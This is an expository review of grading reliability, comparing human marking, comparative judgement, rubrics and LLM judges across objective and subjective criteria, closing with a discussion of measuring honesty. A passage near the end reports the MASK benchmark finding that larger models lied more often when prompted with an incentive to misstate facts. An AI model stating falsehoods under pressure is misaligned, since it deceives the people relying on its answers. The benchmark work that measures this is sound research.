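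In a large study of mathematics assessment, comparing scripts was no more reliable than marking them. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, asked exam writers to produce a paper without worrying about how anyone would mark it, then gave it to 750 students. Fifteen judges compared the scripts, and five others independently compared a sample of 250. The two sets of results correlated at 0.86, although each script had been judged about ten times. When one teacher re-marked almost the same sample using a 16-page mark scheme, the new marks correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, with only one mark per script in each set.

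The markers had some advantages over the judges. All of them had taught for at least ten years, while the judges included first-year doctoral students, who were paid on the assumption that comparing two 11-page scripts would take 72 seconds. It is impressive that the comparisons did nearly as well as the marking, but one might have expected them to do better on such open-ended work.

### Cues that judges share

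Pooling doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. If every judge likes neat handwriting, their rankings may agree well and still be wrong.

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) tested four such cues in a physical education exam. Volunteers copied out 40 scripts so that each existed in two versions. For ten scripts, one version had blanks in place of wrong answers that had earned no marks. For the others, the two versions differed in handwriting, in spelling and grammar, or in neatness. Ten examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four, and no examiner saw both versions of the same script.

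Leaving blanks lowered a script's position by the equivalent of about five marks out of 60, even though the mark scheme gives zero for both blanks and wrong answers. Clearer handwriting raised it by almost as much, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Spelling and neatness made little difference. The sample was small, with ten scripts per cue. Nobody marked the altered scripts for comparison, but the paper cites two earlier studies in which handwriting did not affect the grades that trained examiners gave with detailed mark schemes.

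Jones and Inglis asked their judges what had influenced their judgments. The 13 who replied rated features such as structured presentation and attempting every question about as influential as formal notation and mathematical vocabulary. One said it was hard not to be negative toward students who drew silly pictures.

Other evidence suggests that judges respond to more than surface cues. In a 2021 study by Davies and colleagues, mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of mathematical proof. The non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking, which would be surprising if good grammar and fluent writing were enough to produce agreement. Benton and Gallacher also found no sign that comparison favored long essays more than marking did. Neither finding rules out a bias that experts share. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* therefore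 disputes the claim that the method is "intrinsically valid" because the judges are experts.

Explicit criteria can reduce some biases. ASCD's *Can rubrics reduce grading bias?* describes an experiment by a researcher named Quinn. Teachers graded the same second-grade story about the writer's brother, who was named either Dashawn or Connor to signal the writer's race. When teachers judged only whether the writing was below, at or above grade level, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level than the Connor version. With a rubric, the difference nearly disappeared. But the overall rating scale was unusually vague, so a clearer one might also have reduced the difference.

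### Overall scores and separate scores

Separate scores have their own source of error, the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a person influences every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character.

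These correlations don't show how much the raters erred, because the more intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders. *Nature and consequences of halo error* argues that researchers have never properly separated real correlations from illusory ones, and it recommends a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research. A high correlation between a rubric's scores for accuracy and warmth therefore doesn't prove that graders failed to tell the two apart.

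Changing the order of scoring gives better evidence of influence. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, had teachers score 257 middle-school papers on six-point scales. Some gave an overall score first and then scored six traits, while others scored the traits first. Two further groups gave only an overall score or only trait scores. The averages for the overall score and two of the traits were:

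| | Traits first | Overall score first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

"Conventions", which covers spelling, punctuation and grammar, was the only trait whose scores did not change with the order of scoring. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers who began with the traits kept looking for evidence of accomplishment and gave students the benefit of the doubt, which is harder to do when counting errors. But only six teachers scored the traits first, and they may have been more generous than the others to begin with, wherever the rubric allowed it.

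When different teachers gave the two kinds of score, trait scores averaged 2.81 and overall scores averaged 2.79. The format made almost no difference to how generous the scores were, though the papers may still have ranked in a different order.

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, likewise found no significant difference between overall and analytic scores for undergraduate essays. Each essay received both kinds of score from each of two independent assessors. For 212 essays their guidance described overall levels of quality, and for 62 it described separate criteria. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones did, whichever guidance they used.

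The same person gave both scores, so they may match partly because graders wanted to be consistent. One teacher in Singer and LeMahieu's study said she had to remind herself that her two scores "did not have to match." The finding about experience is also less clear than the paper's title suggests, because experienced assessors may have had more say in the final grade.

Older reviews were more favorable to separate criteria. Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic and accompanied by examples or training. They did not find that rubrics alone make judgments valid. Drawing on their review, HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency for higher education, recommends analytic rubrics for identifying individual students' strengths and holistic ones for cheaper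 large-scale assessment. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also found that rubrics can help graders interpret work in similar ways, but called for more rigorous research. Examples and training could improve overall scoring too, so the reviewed studies don't isolate the effect of splitting a judgment into criteria.

### Jam and dictionaries

In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked between 1st and 44th. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them.

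Writing down reasons differs from using a rubric, whose criteria someone has chosen in advance. A second experiment came closer to rubric scoring by having some students evaluate every attribute of every college course before choosing courses. Those students distinguished less between the courses than a control group did, and their choices matched expert opinion less well.

Later work suggests the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating facts. This fits the idea that analysis helps more with objective questions. The study is weaker evidence against using a rubric to grade tone, because the graders would be trained and the rubric would direct them to relevant qualities. The *Consumer Reports*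 experts had rated the jams on separate qualities such as sweetness and aroma.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied what changes when people see two options together. He asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

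In a closely related study, Hsee (1998) found that when people were each shown only one of two gifts, they rated a $45 scarf as more generous than a $55 coat, because the scarf was expensive for a scarf. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with more than 7,000 people and found an effect of 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.69.

The same thing could easily happen with text. A dog owner who reads an answer listing four symptoms of grape poisoning may not know that four is too few until she sees another answer listing eight. The number of symptoms, like the number of dictionary entries, is objective, so Hsee's result supports comparison wherever graders lack a reference point, including on some objective criteria. A rubric that lists the important symptoms would also provide a reference point. Comparison can draw attention to differences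 that hardly matter to a user who will see only one answer.

### Structured questions and open-ended work

Few of these studies varied the type of criterion directly. In education, the closest comparison is between short, structured questions and essays or open-ended problems, which leave more to the grader's judgment.

Jones and Inglis cite a 1982 study by Murphy in which chief examiners re-marked exams that other examiners had already marked. For two structured biology papers, the correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.98, but for an essay paper in the same subject it was 0.61. In French, it was 0.98 and 0.99 for the structured papers and 0.81 for the essay paper. The number of questions, as well as their type, may contribute to the gap, since errors on many short questions partly cancel out.

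Comparative judgment was about as consistent for open-ended tasks as for ordinary exams in *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement* (Jones, Swan and Pollitt, 2014). The same 23 judges, split into two groups, compared 18 scripts from ordinary mathematics exams and 18 from open-ended tasks such as designing a sports bag. The two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.87 for the ordinary exams and 0.84 for the open-ended tasks, a difference well within chance. Some judges complained that comparing the ordinary exams felt arbitrary, but the judges' combined ranking of these exams had a correlation of 0.91 with the official grades.

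These two studies support the rule of thumb less than they appear to. Agreement between markers fell sharply on open-ended work while agreement between groups of judges barely changed, but each group had judged every script about 18 times. By the formula above, averaging 18 markers would raise Murphy's figures from 0.98 to 0.999 and from 0.61 to 0.97, leaving a gap of 0.03, the same as Jones and colleagues found. The ordinary exams were also harder to compare for reasons unrelated to objectivity. They came from six different papers and ran to as many as 47 pages, while the open-ended scripts had three or four pages.

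Singer and LeMahieu's data come closer to isolating the effect of the criterion, because the same teachers scored different traits of the same papers. When teachers also gave an overall score, two teachers' trait scores were within one point of each other 98% to 100% of the time for conventions and 91% of the time for voice. When teachers scored only the traits, the figures were 90% for conventions, 87% for voice and 95% for word choice. Agreement was usually higher on the more countable trait, but not by much, and agreement within one point is a lenient measure.

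The study did not include pairwise comparisons, so it cannot show whether comparing would have helped more with voice than with conventions. Benton and Gallacher could separate the effect of comparing from that of pooling, but only for overall essay quality. Testing the rule of thumb would take a study like theirs that covered criteria ranging from spelling to voice.

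## How far model judges disagree on objective and subjective criteria

Researchers can run tests on model judges that would be too expensive with human graders. They can show one model the same answer 90 times, give that answer to several other models, and compare all the verdicts with those of human graders. Recent studies have done this and reported results by criterion or type of task, which lets us test whether subjective criteria produce more variable judgments.

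### Asking the same judge again

*The Stability Trap*, a January 2026 paper from the software company Workday, tests how much model judges vary from run to run on both types of criterion. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for invented employees. The same models then judged every text 90 times against yes-or-no rubrics, at their least random output setting. The objective items included a 200-word limit and the use of exact phrases, while the subjective items asked, for example, whether the tone was constructive or motivational.

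Repeated verdicts were slightly more stable on subjective items than on objective ones, though the difference hardly matters in practice. For the two kinds of text, verdicts agreed 99.98% and 99.99% of the time on subjective items, and 99.88% and 99.30% of the time on objective ones. The smallest model's agreement was lowest, at 88.6%, on an objective item that combined several requirements.

But a judge that approves every tone by default is also perfectly stable, so the study also examined the judges' reasons. Software reduced each written justification to a "fingerprint", which was the judge's claimed word count for word limits, the words it quoted for items about particular phrases, and its claim without filler words for most other items. The software then grouped fingerprints with nearly identical meanings. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. If a judge reported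 155 words in 40 of 90 runs and no other number came up as often, its reasoning stability would be 44%.

Median reasoning stability was 90% for objective items and 56% for subjective ones. The two word limits were exceptions among the objective items, at only 19% and 30%, while the other 14 scored between 72% and 99%. Subjective items ranged from 35%, for whether a career statement felt action-oriented, to 83%, for whether it had a punchy slogan.

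Some of that difference comes from the method, because a judge can phrase the same opinion about tone in many ways, while a quotation stays the same. Four objective items also used the judge's claim as the fingerprint, so they are a fairer comparison. They scored between 72% and 95%, and even the lowest scored higher than 12 of the 14 subjective items, so the reasons for subjective verdicts probably do vary more. This variation isn't always a fault, since a judge can call a statement action-oriented because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next without contradicting itself. But if it counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, at least one count is wrong.

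*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability on rubrics for coding work. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software projects five times each, and it gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. Those rubrics mainly checked whether an answer contained particular findings, so the result doesn't show whether grading tone would be as stable.

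A judge's scores are less repeatable when the instructions change. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They converted the scores to a common range and measured how well each judge agreed with itself across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for ToxiGen, where judges rate how toxic a statement is, and 0.74 for the chatbot answers in MT-Bench. For Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, the correlation was 0.97 on ToxiGen and 0.48 on MT-Bench, while for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.97 and 0.87. Li and colleagues class toxicity as closer to objective, although people often dispute what counts as toxic.

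### Asking a different judge

Raghavendra and colleagues also had three models grade the same answers. Agreement between any two models had a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.98 between repeated runs of Opus 4.5.

Li and colleagues compared agreement among their six models with agreement among 12 graduate students, using 25 items from each benchmark. They concluded that people remain consistent on subjective tasks while models do not. However, their figures describe the average score of each group, and averaging 12 people hides more individual disagreement than averaging six models does. The averaging formula for several markers can be run backward to estimate the reliability of one rater:

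| Benchmark | What raters judged | 12 people, averaged | 6 models, averaged | One person | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
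| MT-Bench | Quality of chatbot answers | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

On this basis people also agree less about the quality of summaries and chatbot answers than about toxicity, but models' agreement drops much more. Two benchmarks fit the claim badly. Raters agreed well about moral choices, which many people would call subjective, and poorly about truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which is usually a matter of fact. Li and colleagues suggest that raters struggled with TruthfulQA because they had no reference answer.

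The intraclass correlation also falls when answers get similar scores, even if judges disagree no more than usual. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows this with six inexpensive judges and 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 for six questions whose examiners had published no rubric and 0.94 for six questions with detailed rubrics. The gap between the most generous and the harshest judge was about the same for both sets, at 0.080 and 0.085 of full marks respectively. The correlation was lower for the questions without rubrics because the judges gave nearly the same mark to every answer.

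The same effect may have lowered the figures for SummEval and MT-Bench, but it can't fully explain the models' results there, because people distinguished between the same items more consistently than the models did.

Changing the judge can alter conclusions about factual criteria too. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested the effect of telling a chatbot to answer as, say, a cardiologist. Four model judges scored 200 pairs of responses, one written with such a role and one without, on scales from 1 to 5. All four scored the responses with a role higher on depth of expertise, by 0.05 to 0.37 points. But two scored them slightly higher on correctness, by 0.02 and 0.08 points, and the other two scored them lower, by 0.07 and 0.15. Effects this small can easily change sign, but a developer who used only one of these judges would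 not have seen the disagreement.

### Comparing judges with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that agree with each other also agree with people. Its main dataset contains 1,182 chatbot answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on "task quality" (verifiable requirements of the task), "linguistic acceptability" (the language) and "hallucinations" (made-up content). Mukherjee and colleagues call only task quality objective.

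They express agreement as an angle. Each rater's scores for all the answers, minus that rater's average, form a vector with one dimension per answer. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores, the angle θ between their vectors is given by

cos θ = |r|.

The angle is 0° for perfect agreement, 60° for a correlation of 0.5, and 90° for no correlation. For a single criterion, it is just the correlation in different units.

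A judge will correlate better with several people's average score than with one person's, because averaging reduces noise. On task quality, judges' correlation is 0.418 with one person but 0.519 with the average of all three, which is higher than the 0.474 between two people. To avoid giving judges this advantage, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and measured the angle between the average of the other two people and both that person and each judge.

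| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Correlation between a judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Judge-person as a share of person-person | 88% | 58% | 66% |
| Angle of a judge from the other two people | 60.7° | 75.4° | 73.1° |
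| Angle of a person from the other two people | 56.4° | 64.4° | 63.8° |

The judges' angle was 4.3° wider than a person's on task quality, 11.0° wider on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° wider on hallucinations. In each of health, money and everyday life, the judges reached 85–92% of human agreement on task quality and 49–66% on the other two criteria.

Random errors alone can't explain these gaps. On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed with each other as well as two people did. If both groups made independent errors around the same standard, a judge and a person should have agreed about equally well, but their correlation was only 0.207. Dividing the judge-person correlation by the geometric mean of the judge-judge and person-person correlations removes the effect of random errors. The result, which estimates how closely the judges' shared standard matches the people's, is 0.83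 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability.

Averaging five model judges reduced their angle to 67.6° on linguistic acceptability and 65.5° on hallucinations, which is nearly as good as one person. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that averaging more of these judges would never match one person on either criterion. For hallucinations, the projected shortfall is only 0.8°, which is weak support for such a firm conclusion.

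### Is a hallucination subjective?

The bigger problem with the study is that it labels hallucination as subjective. Whether an answer contains made-up facts doesn't depend on the reader's taste, so hallucination is closer to an objective criterion. With that change, the judges reach 88% and 66% of human agreement on the two objective criteria and 58% on linguistic acceptability, the only subjective one. The order still fits the claim, but the gap between the two objective criteria is larger than the gap between hallucination and linguistic acceptability.

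The study also labels "accuracy" subjective in its second dataset, which contains health advice in three Indian languages. On that dataset, the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's scores across clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The dataset merges the work of 15 annotators into one set of scores, so we can't tell from it whether people agreed with one another any better.

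People without time to look things up must judge accuracy by impression, and the three raters did disagree about hallucinations, so one could defend the labels. But if a criterion counts as subjective because raters disagree about it, then people agree less on subjective criteria by definition.

A similar circularity affects a measure that Mukherjee and colleagues use to predict, from human scores alone, which criteria models will judge badly. It estimates how many independent dimensions the three people's scores have. If the raters' scores have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation r, the measure simplifies to

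d = 3 / (1 + 2r²).

Calculating the measure from the human correlations in the table gives about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other two criteria, matching the study's reported values. So the measure is mostly another way of stating how well people agree. It is still useful because an evaluator can collect a few human scores and find out which criteria need care before paying for model judgments.

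In Li and colleagues' data, the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score on the 0–5 scale was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.52 for MT-Bench, the subjective task. But the models' scores were on average 10.2% of the scale away from people's for sentence similarity and only 8.5% away for MT-Bench. The models' scores were no further from people's on MT-Bench, but the errors there were large compared with the differences between the answers. This matters a great deal for ranking answers and much less for estimating roughly how good they are.

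### Empathy and style

Empathy is highly subjective, so ratings of it should be among the least reliable if subjectivity alone makes judgments unreliable. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, three models and a group of crowd workers rated the conversations on 21 criteria. Some results for the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear below as weighted kappas, which penalize large disagreements more than small ones.

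| Criterion | Experts with one another | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Provides emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Is fluent | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Experts agreed well on several criteria that most people would call subjective, including emotional support. They tended to agree most when the criterion had visible signs in the text. For example, someone who encourages a person to elaborate usually asks questions, which a judge can find. They agreed surprisingly little on fluency, perhaps because most of the replies were fluent enough that raters had few differences to judge.

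Gemini agreed best with the experts on the criteria where the experts agreed with one another. Across the 21 criteria, the kappas between Gemini and the experts had a correlation of 0.67 with the kappas among the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings but compared the experts with one another individually, which makes Gemini's overall agreement look better than it should. Even with that advantage, Gemini did far worse than the experts at recognizing when a reply dismissed someone's emotions.

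High agreement among experts also doesn't show that they were right. On six of the criteria, the people who had sought support rated the replies themselves. The experts agreed with them at a median kappa of only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd workers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and crowd workers both inflated their ratings out of politeness. Still, a person's own answer should count for a lot when the question is whether a reply would make them feel understood.

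*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) also found high agreement on an emotional criterion. Two clinically trained raters judged 60 chatbot replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the person, 0.69 for how much it offered a new perspective, and 0.40 for how much it endorsed the person's own account of events. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

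Two model judges agreed with each other about equally well on all three criteria, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.78. Each model's agreement with the average expert rating was also similar across the criteria, at 0.63 to 0.72. An evaluator looking only at the models would not have known that the experts were least sure about endorsement. Untrained raters' agreement was below 0.3 on every criterion, so the high expert figures may be due as much to training as to the criteria.

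Style gave mixed results in the persona study. Three people checked a model judge's verdicts on 100 pairs of responses, and Ji and colleagues report a kappa between the judge and each person:

| Criterion | Kappa with each of three people |
|---|---|
| Stays in the assigned role | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Is correct about the subject | 0.69, 0.73, 0.80 |
| Adds no unsupported specifics | 0.59, 0.49, 0.63 |
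| Uses a suitable tone and genre | 0.36, 0.38, 0.54 |
| Keeps a consistent style | 0.51, 0.06, 0.25 |

The two lowest rows fit the claim that subjective criteria are less reliable, and Ji and colleagues say that the three people also agreed poorly on those criteria. But judges were more reliable on staying in role than on factual correctness, and Ji and colleagues suggest this is because the role gave them something explicit to compare the response with.

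Differences in how many responses passed could also have produced much of this pattern. In the full experiment, responses averaged 89 out of 100 for tone and genre and 88 for consistent style, but only 71 for staying in role. If a judge and a person agree on 90% of verdicts, kappa is 0.44 when each passes 90% of responses and 0.76 when each passes 70%. Those figures are close to the results for tone and for staying in role, so raw agreement on the two may have been similar. Differences in pass rates between criteria can't explain the wide range within consistent style, where the judge's kappa was 0.51 with one person and 0.06 with another.

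The choice of human raters matters for objective criteria too. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge practice consultations between medical students and patients. The model completed checklists of clinical actions and scored qualities such as naturalness from 1 to 5. They compared its judgments with a small set of annotations from six people without medical training. The annotators could judge whether a conversation sounded natural, but they were less qualified to judge whether a student had covered a clinical point properly. Low agreement on the checklist could therefore reflect their lack of medical knowledge rather than any subjectivity in the items.

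### Which version of the claim survives

The table groups criteria by how easily a judge could check them in principle, which sometimes differs from the label in the original study.

| Kind of variation | Study and measure | More checkable criteria | Less checkable criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run, verdicts | *The Stability Trap*, agreement | Format and content rules: 99.3–99.9% | Tone and style: over 99.9% |
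| Run-to-run, reasons | *The Stability Trap*, share of runs giving the commonest reason | Word limits: 19–30%; other rules: 72–99% | Tone and style: 35–83% |
| Run-to-run, verdicts | Raghavendra and colleagues, unanimous in five runs | Findings about code: 99.2% | Not tested |
| Same judge, different scales | Li and colleagues, intraclass correlation | Toxicity: 0.95 | Chatbot answers: 0.74 |
| Between-judge | Li and colleagues, estimated for one model | Sentence similarity: 0.84; truthfulness: 0.43 | Summaries: 0.18; chatbot answers: 0.22 |
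| Between-judge | Mukherjee and colleagues, correlation | Task quality: 0.53; hallucinations: 0.35 | Linguistic acceptability: 0.36 |
| Between-judge | Chi and colleagues, weighted kappa | Endorsement: 0.75 | Soothing: 0.76 |
| Judge-human gap | Mukherjee and colleagues, share of human agreement | Task quality: 88%; hallucinations: 66% | Linguistic acceptability: 58% |
| Judge-human gap | Kumar and colleagues, weighted kappa (experts with one another in parentheses) | Practical advice: 0.74 (0.77) | Emotional support: 0.75 (0.59); dismissing emotions: 0.17 (0.49) |
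| Judge-human agreement | Ji and colleagues, kappa | Correctness: 0.69–0.80; unsupported specifics: 0.49–0.63 | Staying in role: 0.77–0.83; consistent style: 0.06–0.51 |

The claim doesn't hold for run-to-run variation in verdicts as long as the prompt stays the same, though it probably holds for variation in the reasons behind them. It holds on average for differences between judges, and between judges and people, but is a poor guide to any particular criterion. Agreement depends heavily on whether the judge has something definite to check the answer against, such as an official solution, a described role or a question in the text. When Lin removed the official answers from exam questions whose detailed scoring criteria were already gone, the intraclass correlation between judges fell from 0.89 to 0.63, although the questions were just as objective as before.

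Judges may therefore agree more readily on whether an answer to the dog owner acknowledges her fear, which they can see in the text, than on whether its list of symptoms is accurate, which they would have to know or look up. They are most likely to disagree about broad qualities, such as whether the answer is well written or good overall.

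## Why subjective criteria vary more, and what clearer rubrics can fix

Low agreement on a criterion doesn't show what the judges disagree about. Two judges who pick different answers to the dog owner may understand "warm" differently, know different facts, value different qualities, or just have different tastes. A clearer rubric can remove some of these differences but not all.

### Four causes of disagreement

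| Cause | Example | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | One judge takes "warm" to mean friendly, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. | A definition, with examples |
| Missing information | One judge doesn't know that grapes can poison dogs. | The missing fact |
| Different weights | Both judges find the first answer more accurate and the second warmer, but they pick different winners. | A rule for trading accuracy against warmth |
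| Different tastes | One judge finds "Oh no, your poor boy!" comforting, and another finds it cloying. | Nothing in the rubric, though an evaluator can decide whose taste counts |

An evaluator can tell these causes apart by having judges re-score answers they disagreed on, changing one thing at a time. If agreement rises when all the judges get the same definition, the wording was probably unclear. If it rises when they get the same facts, they lacked information. Judges who agree on every criterion but choose different winners are weighing the criteria differently.

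Taste is harder to identify than other causes of disagreement because, once those are ruled out, it is still mixed with careless errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Asking the same judge again helps distinguish taste from error, since judges usually won't repeat a careless mistake but their tastes should persist.

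A definition can also hide differences in taste. If a rubric defines "warm" as "names the reader's emotion", judges will probably agree on which answers qualify, even if they still disagree about which feel warm. So higher agreement is only part of the evidence that a clearer definition has worked.

Disagreement often has several causes at once. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about refusals, even when both answers refused. They might have differed on how dangerous the request was, how to weigh safety against helpfulness, or whether a long apology is more irritating than a plain no.

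### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians, based on criteria that also came from physicians. In each case, usually two physicians judged one chatbot answer on one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

In a statistical model, physicians' general leniency or strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That share includes both disagreement and ordinary differences between answers, since some answers met a criterion and others didn't.

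The disagreement rate roughly shows how much of the 81.8% comes from judges disagreeing about the same case and how much from differences between answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two judges disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11 here. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for leniency, about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement, and the other 23 or so are differences between answers.

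The spread in these physicians' leniency was only about a fifth of the spread of their other disagreement, so removing it by asking them to compare answers would probably not have helped much. In the earlier calculation, comparing close pairs became worthwhile only when leniency reached about three-quarters of the noise.

For 8,526 cases, a separate panel process had tagged the kind of uncertainty in the user's question:

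| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). For example, vets can't predict how many grapes will harm a particular dog, but they can agree that an answer should state this uncertainty. If the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's size or symptoms, one vet may want the answer to ask about them, while another may want it to recommend going straight to a clinic.

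The result suggests that evaluators should add missing context to their test questions before they rewrite their criteria. But nobody tested whether adding that context reduces disagreement. The comparison also didn't hold the criterion fixed, so the incomplete questions may also have had harder criteria. The three categories together explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

The wording of the criteria explains even less. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the parts of each criterion as factual, procedural or evaluative. A criterion one standard deviation more evaluative than average had about 22% higher odds of disagreement, which fits the claim that subjective criteria vary more. But wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

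Most of the disagreement is therefore unexplained, and some of it may be random. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, many of their apparent differences of opinion would disappear or reverse on a second reading.

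### Splitting honesty into parts

Honesty seems subjective partly because the word covers several different things. At least four of them matter for a chatbot's answer:

| Part of honesty | What the judge needs | Can a judge check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its statements are true | A reliable source | Yes, for most factual claims |
| Its stated confidence fits the evidence | The evidence, or results for many similar claims | Partly |
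| It omits nothing that would change the reader's mind | A list of the relevant facts | Partly, once someone has decided what belongs on the list |
| It says what the speaker believes | The speaker's answers to the same question in other settings | Not from the answer alone |

Confidence is easier to check across many answers than in one. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 claims, about 90 of them should be true. A single claim can turn out false even if 90% confidence was reasonable.

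The warm answer to the dog owner clearly fails on truth, but whether it is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it "believes". If the model consistently treats grapes as safe, the answer is an honest mistake. If it warns other users about grapes, it had the information to contradict what it told this owner. A judge who sees only the answer can't tell which is the case.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a way to check this last part. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, at least three times, to see whether the model answers consistently. Ren and colleagues treat that consistent answer as the model's belief.

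A model judge then extracts the value stated under pressure and the value given in neutral conditions, and a program compares them. If the two differ, the tested model has lied. If the neutral answer differs from the truth, the tested model is inaccurate. Ren and colleagues chose this procedure because asking a judge whether the two responses matched was unreliable. The automated results agreed with their own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labeled examples.

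Distinguishing honesty from accuracy changed the results. Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A rubric that treated honesty as factual accuracy would have favored those models, even though they tended to lie more under pressure.

MASK makes honesty checkable by counting only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts as lies, so dodging the question or misleading by leaving something out does not count as lying.

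Model judges find omissions hard to catch, even when they have the full source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with accurate notes of medical consultations and introduced one error into each, either by removing a fact or by adding or altering one. They gave the transcripts and notes to eight model judge designs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling an accurate note from one with an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

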